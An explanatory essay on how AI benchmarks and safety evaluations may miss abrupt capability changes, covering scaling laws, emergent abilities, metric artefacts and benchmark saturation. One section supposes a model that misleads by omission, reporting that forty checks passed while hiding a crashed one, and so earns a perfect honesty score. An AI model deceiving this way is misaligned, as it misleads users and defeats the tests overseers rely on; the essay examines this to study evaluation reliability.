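# Why AI benchmarks can fail to predict the next generation of models, and the risk of sudden capability jumps

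## What is the worry about benchmarks and the next model?

Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The tasks may be exam questions, programming problems or long jobs at a computer, and the scoring rule, or metric, turns a model's outputs into a number. Safety tests, often called evals, work in much the same way but measure potentially harmful abilities, such as hacking, or bad conduct, such as deception. People develop these tests on existing models and adjust them until the results distinguish those models. They then use the results to judge models that nobody has trained yet. The worry is that the next model may differ abruptly from its predecessors in a way that tests fitted to those predecessors do not detect.

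Benchmark results can strongly affect AI funding and safety decisions. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, recounts how a 1987 speech-to-text benchmark showed that the best AI at the time did no better than simple statistical methods, which helped cause a long funding shortage. In 2012, a neural network started the current AI boom by beating every other method on the ImageNet image-classification benchmark. Developers now also use evals to decide which systems need stronger safeguards in areas such as biology, cybersecurity and autonomous research, according to *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a paper by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere.

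### How developers make a model and guess its scores

In pretraining, the first of two stages in making a language model, developers train a neural network on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The pretraining loss is the average error of those predictions. It is calculated as minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text (Hanada, 2026, *Deep Learning for Physicists*). A probability of one in ten gives a loss of about 2.3, one half gives about 0.69, and certainty gives zero. Small differences add up over a passage. If the loss per token falls by ΔL, the probability that the model assigns to a text of n tokens rises by a factor of e^(nΔL). For a text of 200 tokens, a fall of 0.05 multiplies that probability by e^10, or about 22,000.

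After pretraining, a model continues text, which is often not what its user wants. Given a question, it may produce a string of related questions. Developers then train the model further, which is called post-training. In instruction tuning, they train it on pairs of instructions and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model rates highly.

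The effect of post-training can depend on a model's size. Hanada describes the original instruction-tuning experiments, in which researchers left one type of task out of the tuning data and then tested the tuned models on it. Tuning helped models of 68 billion and 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and hurt models of 8 billion or fewer. A researcher who had tested only the small models would have wrongly concluded that tuning hurts large ones too.

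Small models are a much better guide to pretraining loss. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss or score to model size, data or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). In the fit that Hanada presents, loss scales as N^(−0.076) with the number of parameters N, and as C^(−0.050) with compute C. These exponents are small, so doubling the parameters lowers the loss by only about 5%, and halving the loss takes about 10,000 times as many parameters. The law became influential because it holds over many orders of magnitude, which lets developers train cheap small models to predict the loss of an expensive large one.

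Performance still depends on how developers divide compute between model size and training data. The first analysis suggested that, as compute grows, developers should enlarge the model much faster than the data. A later one found that the two should grow at the same rate. Its evidence was Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same compute because it was trained on four times as much data.

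Nobody wants a model for its loss, however. Users and safety teams care about the downstream score, which is performance on a task such as arithmetic or coding. The usual forecast gets there in two steps, from compute to loss and from loss to score. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), a paper on preparing training data, fits both steps on models of about a billion parameters or fewer and then extrapolates. In common notation the two formulas are:

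L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

S(L) = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

In the loss formula, E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and A and α determine how fast the rest shrinks as compute grows. In the score formula, g is the score a model would get by guessing, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between g and full marks, and k determines how sharply the score changes around L₀.

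To illustrate this curve with invented values, suppose a test has four options per question, so that g is 0.25, and that k is 10 and L₀ is 2.0. As the loss falls from 2.4 to 2.2, 2.0, 1.8 and 1.6, the predicted score rises from 26% to 34%, 63%, 91% and 99%. The loss falls evenly, but the score rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Someone who knows k and L₀ can predict this pattern, but someone who has only the first two scores, each with some noise, has to guess where the curve will turn and how sharply.

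The step from loss to score is the weaker of the two. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that it assumes average loss on held-out text is enough to predict the score on every task, and that an S-shaped curve describes the relation. The first assumption looks doubtful, since *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports models with the same loss but different task performance. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that scores closely followed a simple linear law in only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to the setup could completely change the trend.

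Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They attribute part of the problem to the two-step method, in which errors compound, and report that predicting scores directly from the training budget extrapolates better. Their evidence comes from models of up to 17 billion parameters, two mixtures of training data and a set of popular tasks. The result is encouraging for developers who keep to a known training recipe, but it doesn't establish whether the predictions would hold if the recipe changed.

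### Wang's argument

On 17 May 2026 Lun Wang published an essay with the title "Your Evals Will Break and You Won't See It Coming". Wang has a doctorate in computer science from UC Berkeley and worked on post-training for Gemini, Google DeepMind's family of models, so he knows the practice from the inside. As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs like this:

1. Evaluation sits upstream of training. Developers use test results to decide what to train and what to release, so a fault in the tests carries through to the model.
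2. Developers build and tune their tests on models that already exist.
3. Models can change abruptly from one generation to the next, in ability or in conduct.
4. The field lacks order parameters, that is, quantities that mark which regime a system is in and would show it passing from one regime to another.
5. Therefore, when an abrupt change comes, tests tuned on the old regime can go on giving normal-looking results, and developers have no other instrument that would alert them.

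The claim about training is well founded. RLHF Book's *Lecture 12*, part of a course on post-training, says that developers use benchmark numbers to choose data mixtures, training settings and which checkpoint (a saved copy of a model partway through training) to release. If that is right, a change that benchmarks miss also affects what developers train next. Developers clearly tune their tests on existing models, since they have no others.

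Wang's argument depends mostly on the claim about abrupt change, which is empirical. Reports from 2022 of abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked support the claim. So does "grokking", in which a small network that has long since memorised its training examples suddenly begins to get new ones right. One objection is that many of the reported jumps come from the scoring rule and not from the model. If that explained all the jumps, Wang's argument would be much weaker, although tests could still fail in slower ways.

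The term "order parameter" comes from physics. When a piece of iron gets hot enough, it stops being a magnet. Its magnetisation is the order parameter. This is nonzero below a critical temperature and zero above it, so a physicist can tell which phase the iron is in by measuring it. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes the two standard kinds of transition. In a continuous transition the order parameter grows smoothly from zero, with growing fluctuations, and in a discontinuous one it jumps. Researchers who apply these terms to neural networks replace temperature with training time, learning rate or model scale, and magnetisation with a measure such as accuracy on new examples.

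Wang is right that pretraining loss is not an order parameter. In the invented example above, it fell by the same amount at every step while the score went from guessing to near full marks. A benchmark score doesn't work in general either, because someone must first have written a benchmark for the behaviour in question. But the lack of an order parameter is not in itself evidence that a transition is coming. Physicists have independent grounds for thinking that iron has two phases, while nobody can yet say which regimes language models have, or whether "regime" is more than a figure of speech.

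Wang also imagines a model that misleads by omission while every statement it makes is true. As an invented example, suppose a developer tests honesty by checking each sentence of an answer against the facts. This is a sensible test for older models, whose dishonesty consisted of false sentences. Now a user asks the new model whether a program is ready for release. The model truthfully replies that forty checks passed, but leaves out that the most important check crashed. It gets a perfect honesty score. The test works as its designers intended, yet the score no longer measures honesty. This is only a thought experiment, so it cannot show that models will actually behave this way.

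The essay's title is also stronger than these premises justify. They support the claim that evals may break and that developers would then be unlikely to notice. Concluding that evals *will* break also requires the premise that an abrupt change of the right kind is coming.

### Four ways to miss a change

Developers usually run a suite of benchmarks rather than a single one. A suite tuned on current models can miss a change in the next model in at least four ways.

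Models may be scoring near the test's floor, which is about what they would get by guessing. On a test of 100 questions with four options each, a model that guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer has a one-in-four chance on each guess. If three successive models know the answers to 1%, 2% and 4% of the questions, their expected scores are 25.75, 26.5 and 28. Luck alone typically moves a score by about four points, so the gains from these two doublings of ability can't be distinguished from luck. From those three scores, a forecaster couldn't tell whether the next model is more likely to know 8% of the answers, for an expected score of 31, or 60%, for an expected score of 70.

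*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) notes that in practice, small models and early checkpoints can all have indistinguishable accuracies on hard reasoning tasks, which leaves a forecaster with no trend to fit.

A test can also reach its ceiling. Imagine another test of 100 questions, two of which have faulty answer keys, so the top score in practice is 98. Three successive models score 96, 98 and 98. On a harder test, which nobody has written yet, they would have scored 10, 20 and 30. The next model scores 98 again, but would have scored 80 on the harder test. The recorded scores show no change between the third and fourth models, even though that was the largest improvement in the series.

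*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when it can no longer reliably tell the best models apart. The paper examined 60 widely used benchmarks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, counts 29 of the 60 as having high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The rate was 54.5% for benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% for those under two years old, a difference that was not statistically significant. Saturation is not always bad, according to *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, because if the test was valid it can mean that models have solved the task. It becomes a problem when people keep treating a saturated test as a measure of progress.

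A suite may also contain no item that covers the new behaviour, and a finer scale or harder questions of the same kind would not fix this. For example, no item in Wang's imagined honesty test checks for omissions, so the test misses a model that misleads by leaving things out. Pretraining makes such gaps likely. Developers train a model to predict text rather than to perform a list of tasks, so, as Hanada remarks, it may learn tasks that nobody knows about yet. Coverage also depends on what is easy to test. ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained*, a piece on national leaders' use of AI, says that enormous effort goes into testing models on coding, where experiments are easy and the stakes lower, while people know very little about models as advisers on strategy.

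Finally, scores that used to move together can stop doing so. Testers can't measure everything, so they rely on proxies, for example using loss to estimate general ability or exam questions to estimate professional skill. A proxy works as long as new models resemble the old ones in the relevant respects. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 reasoning models (models that write out long working before they answer) by their loss on ordinary web text, then compared this ranking with the models' results on six hard benchmarks. The average rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.36. A measure they built from how closely each model's predictions followed expert solutions reached 0.81, so the predictions did contain information about benchmark performance that the usual proxy mostly missed.

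*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* contains an even clearer case, which its researchers found while looking for a way around the benchmark ceiling. They tested whether the way a model solves easy questions predicts how well it would do on hard ones. They took questions that the three best earlier models had all answered correctly, had a language model compare pairs of correct solutions, and used the comparisons to estimate ability, with models from the previous six months as the reference. This worked well for 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026. The mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for assuming that each new model was as able as the average earlier one.

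Then they reran the method on early 2025, when the first reasoning models appeared in their data. In mathematics, the error was 0.24 for three conventional models and 6.20 for five reasoning models. The method underestimated the reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units on the study's scale of ability. The length of the written working did not fully explain the error, which was still 3.37 after the researchers removed length as a factor.

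Eight models are a small sample, and the researchers chose this period because they had already seen the method fail there. Still, the result bears directly on Wang's argument, because the same paper found that the comparison method's error did not grow with how much better a new model was than the reference models. The method seems to have failed in early 2025 because a different kind of model arrived. A forecaster who had checked it only against stronger models of the familiar kind would have had no warning.

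### Steep, unforeseen, unmeasured, dangerous

People who discuss sudden jumps often don't distinguish between the claims that the change was steep, that it was unforeseen, that it went unmeasured, and that it was dangerous. Each claim can be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

Showing that scores rose steeply requires results from several models on the same test and metric, plotted against a stated variable such as release date or compute. A large jump between two releases may look steep when plotted by date but gradual when plotted by compute, if the later model used a hundred times as much.

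Whether a change was unforeseen depends on what forecasters expected, as shown by forecasts they wrote down beforehand. The climb from 34% to 91% in the S-curve example is steep, but anyone with the right values of k and L₀ would have predicted it. A score can also surprise everybody by drifting slowly away from its predicted path.

A change goes unmeasured when the tests in use at the time fail to register it, as in the ceiling example. Researchers can sometimes measure the change later by writing a better test and running the old models on it, provided that someone has kept them. Wang's argument is hard to settle from the historical record because the literature includes only the jumps that some test eventually detected, and these are a poor guide to how many changes no test has detected.

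How dangerous an ability is depends on what people could do with it, what a model could do with the access it has, and the safeguards in place. Skill at breaking into computers can reach the point where it does serious harm even if it rises smoothly and as forecast, while an abrupt gain in unscrambling words harms nobody. Wang's warning matters to safety only if some change is both unmeasured and dangerous. Steepness makes this worse mainly by leaving testers less time to notice the change. They may have several releases in which to notice a slow change, but may have none if it is steep.

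## What were larger models suddenly able to do?

The claim that language models gain abilities abruptly as they grow dates mostly from 2022. The evidence came from OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Each is a family of models that differ mainly in size, so researchers could plot a test score against size and see where the score began to rise.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, reported that pretraining loss fell smoothly with scale, while scores on particular tasks could stay near zero and then rise sharply. The paper explained that these patterns are compatible because any single task is a tiny part of everything a model predicts. It compared this to the weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than a seasonal average.

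GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model was right 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on 57 subjects in which guessing earns 25%, Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. Google's program-writing models are a weaker example. The share of their programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% when the model doubled in size, after barely changing over the previous hundredfold increase.

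The large GPT-3 model was probably not reciting sums from its training text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that only 17 of 2,000 three-digit addition problems from the test turned up in a search of the training data. The model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, which suggests it was attempting the calculation.

Ganguli and colleagues thought the mismatch mattered for policy. Because loss is predictable, a company can estimate what a larger model will cost and be fairly confident that it will be better overall, which makes the investment less risky. But the company can't tell beforehand which abilities the model will have, and some may be harmful. The researchers therefore expected more organisations to build and release large models without fully knowing what the models could do. They also warned that research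 on small models may miss harms that appear only in large ones.

Researchers asked language models to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, a task they believe nobody should give to a language model. The largest model they tested, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS, an existing risk-scoring algorithm. When the prompt stated defendants' race, the model wrongly flagged Black defendants who did not reoffend at 2.21 times the rate of white defendants who did not. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92. The disparity grew smoothly with model size, so the experiment is an example of a harmful ability that nobody had measured rather than one that appeared suddenly.

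Their proposals included evaluation tools that search for new abilities, and a systematic study of how often jumps occur and whether any signal precedes them. They had the impression, which they called anecdotal, that jumps occur in a minority of tasks but are not especially rare.

### A list of thresholds

Later that year, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected many such cases and called them emergent abilities, meaning abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have. On a graph of score against scale, the score stays near chance up to some threshold, then rises well above chance. The paper adds that nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the trend from smaller models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), reports that this is the definition academic papers use most.

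The definition combines two claims, that the rise was steep and that it was unforeseen. The second is almost automatically true when all the small models score at chance, because a line fitted to those scores stays at chance for every model size. A forecaster who used other information about the small models might have done better.

Most of the examples use few-shot prompting, in which the tester puts a few solved problems in the prompt and then adds a new question. One-shot prompting uses one solved problem and zero-shot prompting uses none. The model's parameters do not change, so the tests measure what it can do without training on the task itself.

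Wei and colleagues plotted scores mainly against training compute. In their table of models, the compute C is about six times the number of parameters N multiplied by the number of training tokens D:

C ≈ 6·N·D

OpenAI trained the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, for example, which comes to about 2.3 × 10^22 operations (FLOP). Some of the thresholds they list are:

| Ability | First model to show it | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
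|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after training to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10^19 |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Maths word problems with chain-of-thought prompting | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| MMLU, average over 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
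| TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Word in Context, a test of word meanings | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

A threshold in this table marks the first sign of an ability, which can be far short of competence. The model credited with three-digit arithmetic got only 8% of its additions right. Researchers later rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with partial credit and disputed that there had been a jump at all. Thresholds also differ between model families. On a test that mixed three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 first showed some ability at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, but LaMDA did so only at about 10^23, with 68 billion parameters.

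The graphs also have wide gaps between models. On MMLU, GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, on average, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better. But the two largest GPT-3 models differ in compute by a factor of about 14, the two largest Gopher models by 43 and the two largest Chinchilla models by 66. Without models in between, nobody can tell how abruptly scores rose.

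Wei and colleagues also count a technique as emergent if it has no effect, or does harm, until models reach a certain scale. In chain-of-thought prompting, the solved examples in the prompt include intermediate reasoning steps, and the model writes similar steps before its answer. Among LaMDA models, this beat ordinary prompting on maths word problems only in those trained with about 10^23 FLOP or more. Wei and colleagues also include instruction tuning because it helped large models and hurt small ones.

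Many of the examples come from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many contributors. The tasks range from answering questions in Persian to unscrambling words. Two of the paper's authors sorted 210 of them by hand. They classed 67 as emergent, 58 as smoothly improving and 45 as flat, meaning that no model beat chance. The other 40 fitted none of these groups, some because they had too few questions. About a third of the tasks were emergent, which fits the impression of Ganguli and colleagues. No clear pattern explained which tasks jumped. Arithmetic tasks jumped relatively rarely, even though they had supplied some of the earliest examples.

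The researchers who sorted the tasks acknowledge that this required judgement, because they had to decide what counted as near chance. They listed a task about the elements of the periodic table as improving smoothly. But according to Berti and colleagues, the BIG-bench researchers had found that the same task scored high on "breakthroughness", their own measure of sudden improvement.

Wei's longer list, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, is less impressive than it sounds because it counts 51 MMLU subjects as separate abilities. Of those, 44 appeared at the same step, between Chinchilla models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, and may reflect one broad improvement across subjects.

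### Word in Context

The most instructive case is Word in Context (WiC), a benchmark in which the model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "bank" might mean the side of a river in one sentence and a lender in the other. Random guessing scores 50%.

The largest GPT-3 model scored 49.4% on the official test with 32 solved examples in the prompt, and its developers tried several other phrasings without success. Yet GPT-3 did well on many other tasks, and BERT-Large, a much smaller model trained specifically for this task, scored 69.6%. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* suggested that GPT-3 might do worse on tasks that involve looking back and comparing two passages because it predicts each token only from those before it, while BERT uses the text on both sides. GPT-3 was also weak on other tests of that kind. The paper therefore proposed building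 a model of GPT-3's size that used the text on both sides.

Chinchilla, with nearly twice GPT-3's training compute, also stayed at chance on WiC with one example in the prompt. A plausible explanation was that both models process text in only one direction, and GPT-3's developers had proposed changing that architecture. Google's PaLM also processes text in one direction, but its 540-billion-parameter version, trained with about eight times GPT-3's compute, beat chance on WiC. More scale was enough, without the proposed change.

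*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports earlier WiC scores that are harder to interpret. The 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA scored 48.6% with no examples, 51.3% with one and 58.5% with several. The 58.5% could have been an early sign of improvement, but GPT-3 had also reached about 55% with several examples on the development questions, which researchers use for trial runs, and that gain disappeared on the official test. With one example, the Microsoft and NVIDIA model was still close to chance despite having almost as many parameters as PaLM, so parameter count alone does not explain PaLM's success.

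WiC is a single benchmark, and its result doesn't mean every flat score will rise with more compute. In the BIG-bench lists, 87 tasks were flat for every model before PaLM. PaLM models beat chance on 42 of them. The other 45 stayed flat, including finding checkmate in one move and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles that later models have largely solved. The earlier scores were near chance on all 87 tasks, so they didn't show which ones PaLM would improve on.

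### Why the thresholds moved

Size does not explain all of PaLM's gains. Of the 42 tasks on Wei's list, 3 became possible with the 8-billion-parameter PaLM and 14 with the 62-billion-parameter version. Both models had fewer parameters and used less training compute than the largest GPT-3 model, which had failed on all 17. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM benefited from better training data, with more code and more languages, and from design details such as how it encodes digits. Nobody had tested these differences one at a time, because training so many large models would have cost too much.

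Wei and colleagues warned that better data, architectures or training methods can lower the scale at which an ability appears. Instruction tuning, for example, first seemed to need at least 68 billion parameters, but another team soon achieved similar behaviour with 11 billion, using a different architecture. OpenAI then used human feedback to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose answers human raters preferred to those of much larger models.

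The threshold also looks different depending on whether researchers plot results against parameters or compute. Chinchilla beat chance on MMLU with a quarter of Gopher's parameters but almost the same compute. Wei and colleagues plotted these results against each model's loss as well, a measure of how well it predicts ordinary text, and later researchers have argued that loss is a better guide than size.

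Saying that an ability "emerges at size X" therefore means only that the smallest model to succeed, among those trained and tested by then, was size X. That makes it a poor basis for a safety rule. If a regulator had exempted every model smaller than GPT-3 from testing because GPT-3 had failed, it would have missed the 17 tasks on which smaller PaLM models succeeded.

Wei and colleagues also looked for improvement below the thresholds. They took six BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA models of up to about 27 billion parameters scored near chance, and calculated the models' cross-entropy on the correct answers, using the same formula as pretraining loss. Cross-entropy improved with model size even while the scores did not. For example, if a model raises the probability of a correct answer from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the loss on that answer halves, from 9.2 to 4.6, but the model will still almost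 always answer wrongly.

The improving loss showed that small models were making progress, but it did not show at what scale accuracy would rise sharply. On the three multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together at first and separated only at about the scale where accuracy rose. The researchers also rescored three tasks that require written answers, using metrics that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. They concluded that strict scoring was at best an incomplete explanation of emergence.

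## Can the choice of metric create a jump?

A year after Wei and colleagues' paper, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) gave strict scoring a much larger role in explaining emergence. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, they argued that models' outputs may improve gradually with size, and that the way researchers score them can make this improvement look like a jump, known as a metric artefact.

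The researchers had in mind two common metrics that give no partial credit. Exact match gives an answer one point if every token is right and zero otherwise. Multiple-choice grade gives one point if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option, and zero otherwise.

### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

Suppose that a model's loss per token on some task falls as a power law in its number of parameters N:

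loss(N) = (N/c)^(−α)

Here c and α are positive constants. Reversing the logarithm in the loss gives the probability p of getting one token right:

p(N) = e^(−loss(N)) = e^(−(N/c)^(−α))

This rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. Now suppose that the right answer is L tokens long (L stands for length here, not loss) and that an error on one token makes errors on the others no more or less likely. Then:

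exact match ≈ p^L

expected number of wrong tokens ≈ L(1 − p)

The expected number of wrong tokens is close to the token edit distance, which is how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. For a five-digit answer, with each digit as one token, the two ways of scoring give:

| Chance p that a digit is right | Loss per digit | Exact match | Expected wrong digits |
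|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.24% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 77% | 0.25 |

Each gain of 0.1 in p reduces the number of wrong digits by half a digit on average, whatever the starting value of p. The same gain raises exact match by less than one percentage point when p goes from 0.3 to 0.4, but by 33 points when it goes from 0.85 to 0.95. Someone who looked only at exact match might think that the model had suddenly learned to add.

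Multiple-choice grade produces jumps in a different way. If a question has two options and the probability a model gives the right one rises from 0.45 to 0.55, the grade goes from zero to one. The Brier score, here the squared difference between 1 and that probability, only improves from 0.30 to 0.20. If the probability passes 0.5 on many questions at about the same model size, the average grade jumps.

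In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump increases gradually with training, but her chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply.

Under the power law above, exact match equals e^(−L(N/c)^(−α)), so a larger L has the same effect as a larger c. On the usual graph, with a logarithmic axis for model size, a longer answer therefore shifts the curve to the right without changing its shape. The curve's steepness depends on α, the rate at which the loss on that task falls. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes longer answers as producing steeper jumps, which is true on a graph of exact match against p but not on this one.

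GPT-3's score on three-digit addition rose from 8% at 13 billion parameters to 80% at 175 billion, which the formula fits with an α of about 0.93. With that value, the formula gives a score of about 0.5% at 6 billion parameters, in line with the reported figure of less than 1%. This is a rough calculation from very few points, but it implies that the loss on these sums roughly halved with each doubling in model size, far faster than loss falls on ordinary text. If the formula is right, the improvement was already fast, and measuring it by exact match made it look more sudden.

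### Scores of zero

Schaeffer and colleagues also blamed small test sets. A test of 100 questions can measure accuracy only in steps of one percentage point. A model that gets each digit right with probability p = 0.3 has a true exact-match rate of 0.24% on five-digit answers. The chance that it gets all 100 questions wrong is (1 − 0.0024)^100, or about 78%. The tester would most likely record a zero and conclude that the model cannot do the task, although it is right about 240 times as often as random digits would be. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one right answer, the tester would need about 1,230 questions.

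Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, detected smaller success rates by having the model attempt each question many times. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers until a fixed number are right, then divides that number by the total number of attempts to estimate the success rate. With a limit of about 100,000 attempts per question, they detected success rates of around 1 in 100,000 in small models, and these rates rose steadily with model size. On Emoji Movie, a BIG-bench task that researchers often cite as emergent, their 2.4-billion-parameter model succeeded about 0.26% of the time.

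The method requires extra computation, and it doesn't yet work on multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses obscure small improvements. Many of the best-known emergent abilities, including the MMLU results, come from such tests.

### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the GPT-3 family because the public could query it. Four models were available, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Each model multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt.

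Under exact match, answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance and reported smooth improvement, so the difference could only come from the scoring. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. Exact match fell roughly geometrically with answer length, and the number of errors grew roughly in proportion to length, as the formulas predict.

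Berti and colleagues dispute that the new curves are smooth. They point to irregularities at several answer lengths in both tasks, and note that Schaeffer and colleagues describe the match with their formula as qualitative and give no error bounds or statistical test. They also object that the graph for the larger test set has a logarithmic accuracy axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look modest. The rise is large, as they say, but the formula predicts a large rise in exact match, and the logarithmic axis shows that the small models scored above zero. A bigger problem is that there are only four models and the two largest differ in size by a factor of 26, which makes it hard to tell a smooth curve from an abrupt one under any metric.

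Berti and colleagues also question whether edit distance measures arithmetic ability. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724. Edit distance gives the answers 2,724 and 9,725 the same score because each has one wrong digit, although the first is off by 7,000 and the second by one. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Koyejo explains that the purpose was to give partial credit, based on how well a model predicts the first digit, then the second, and so on. Partial credit is reasonable for studying how a model's predictions improve with size, but it is a poor measure of whether the model understands addition.

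The assumption that errors are independent is a bigger problem. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it is false, and in an appendix that the error rate also varies from token to token. They defend the formula as an approximation that reproduces the general shape of the published jumps.

The approximation can be far off. For example, if five-digit answers have an average of one wrong digit each, p is 0.8. Exact match is then 33% if the errors are independent, 0% if every answer has exactly one wrong digit, and 80% if a fifth of the answers are entirely wrong and the rest are perfect. A model could therefore go from getting every sum slightly wrong to getting four out of five right with no change in its average edit distance. In that case, exact match would show a real change that the continuous metric would not.

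Evidence from later models suggests that arithmetic errors cluster. *Tokenization Counts* (2024) examined what happens when a model reads numbers as chunks of digits, split from left to right. Accuracy on addition dropped to 8.25% when the answer had more digits than either input, but was much higher when the answer was the same length as one of the inputs. These errors depend on a feature of the whole problem, so they are unlikely to be independent across tokens.

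Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that the independent-error formula fits the accuracy of modern models on long arithmetic-like tasks badly. In their alternative, small errors build up in the attention mechanism, the part of the network that selects which earlier tokens to use, and the model gives a wrong token once the accumulated error passes a threshold. Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which errors can plausibly go. When q is 2, accuracy on a task of length c is:

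accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time at length 10. At length 20, it would be right 90% of the time if its errors were independent, but only 53% of the time under this formula. Raju and Netrapalli tested the general formula on three models and eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. It fitted well in most cases but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. It did fit after the prompt made the model follow a fixed procedure, which suggests the model had been using different methods for sums of different lengths.

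*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) corrects the independent-error formula in the opposite direction. It proposes that most of the risk of error comes from a few key tokens, whose number grows more slowly than the length of the text, so accuracy on long outputs should fall more gently than p^L. These proposals are about longer tasks and don't directly test what happens as models get larger, but they make it risky to calculate a larger model's exact-match score from an average error rate alone.

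### Which metrics had the jumps?

If a jump reflects a change in the model, Schaeffer and colleagues reasoned, it should appear under any reasonable metric. If it is an artefact, it should appear only under some. They could not query most of the models in BIG-bench, so they analysed published results, which give a curve of score against size for each combination of task, metric and model family. They rated the curves with a measure from the BIG-bench researchers:

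emergence score = ± (highest result − lowest result) / √(median squared change between neighbouring sizes)

The sign is positive if the best result came from a larger model than the worst result did. A curve that stays nearly flat and then rises steeply gets a high score because its total range is large and its typical step is small.

Of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed signs of emergence. In Wei's hand-sorted list, jumps appeared under only 4 metrics, and two of these, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for over 92% of the jumps.

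These counts depend partly on the threshold the researchers chose for a jump, which Berti and colleagues report was an emergence score above 100. Four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump. The 92% is also hard to interpret without knowing how common the two metrics are. If most BIG-bench tasks use them, most of the jumps would appear under them whatever the cause.

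Comparing metrics on the same task avoids that difficulty. The outputs of Google's LaMDA models were available, so Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped under the multiple-choice grade metric. When they rescored the outputs with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared. This is better evidence than the counts, but according to Berti and colleagues it covers only three tasks.

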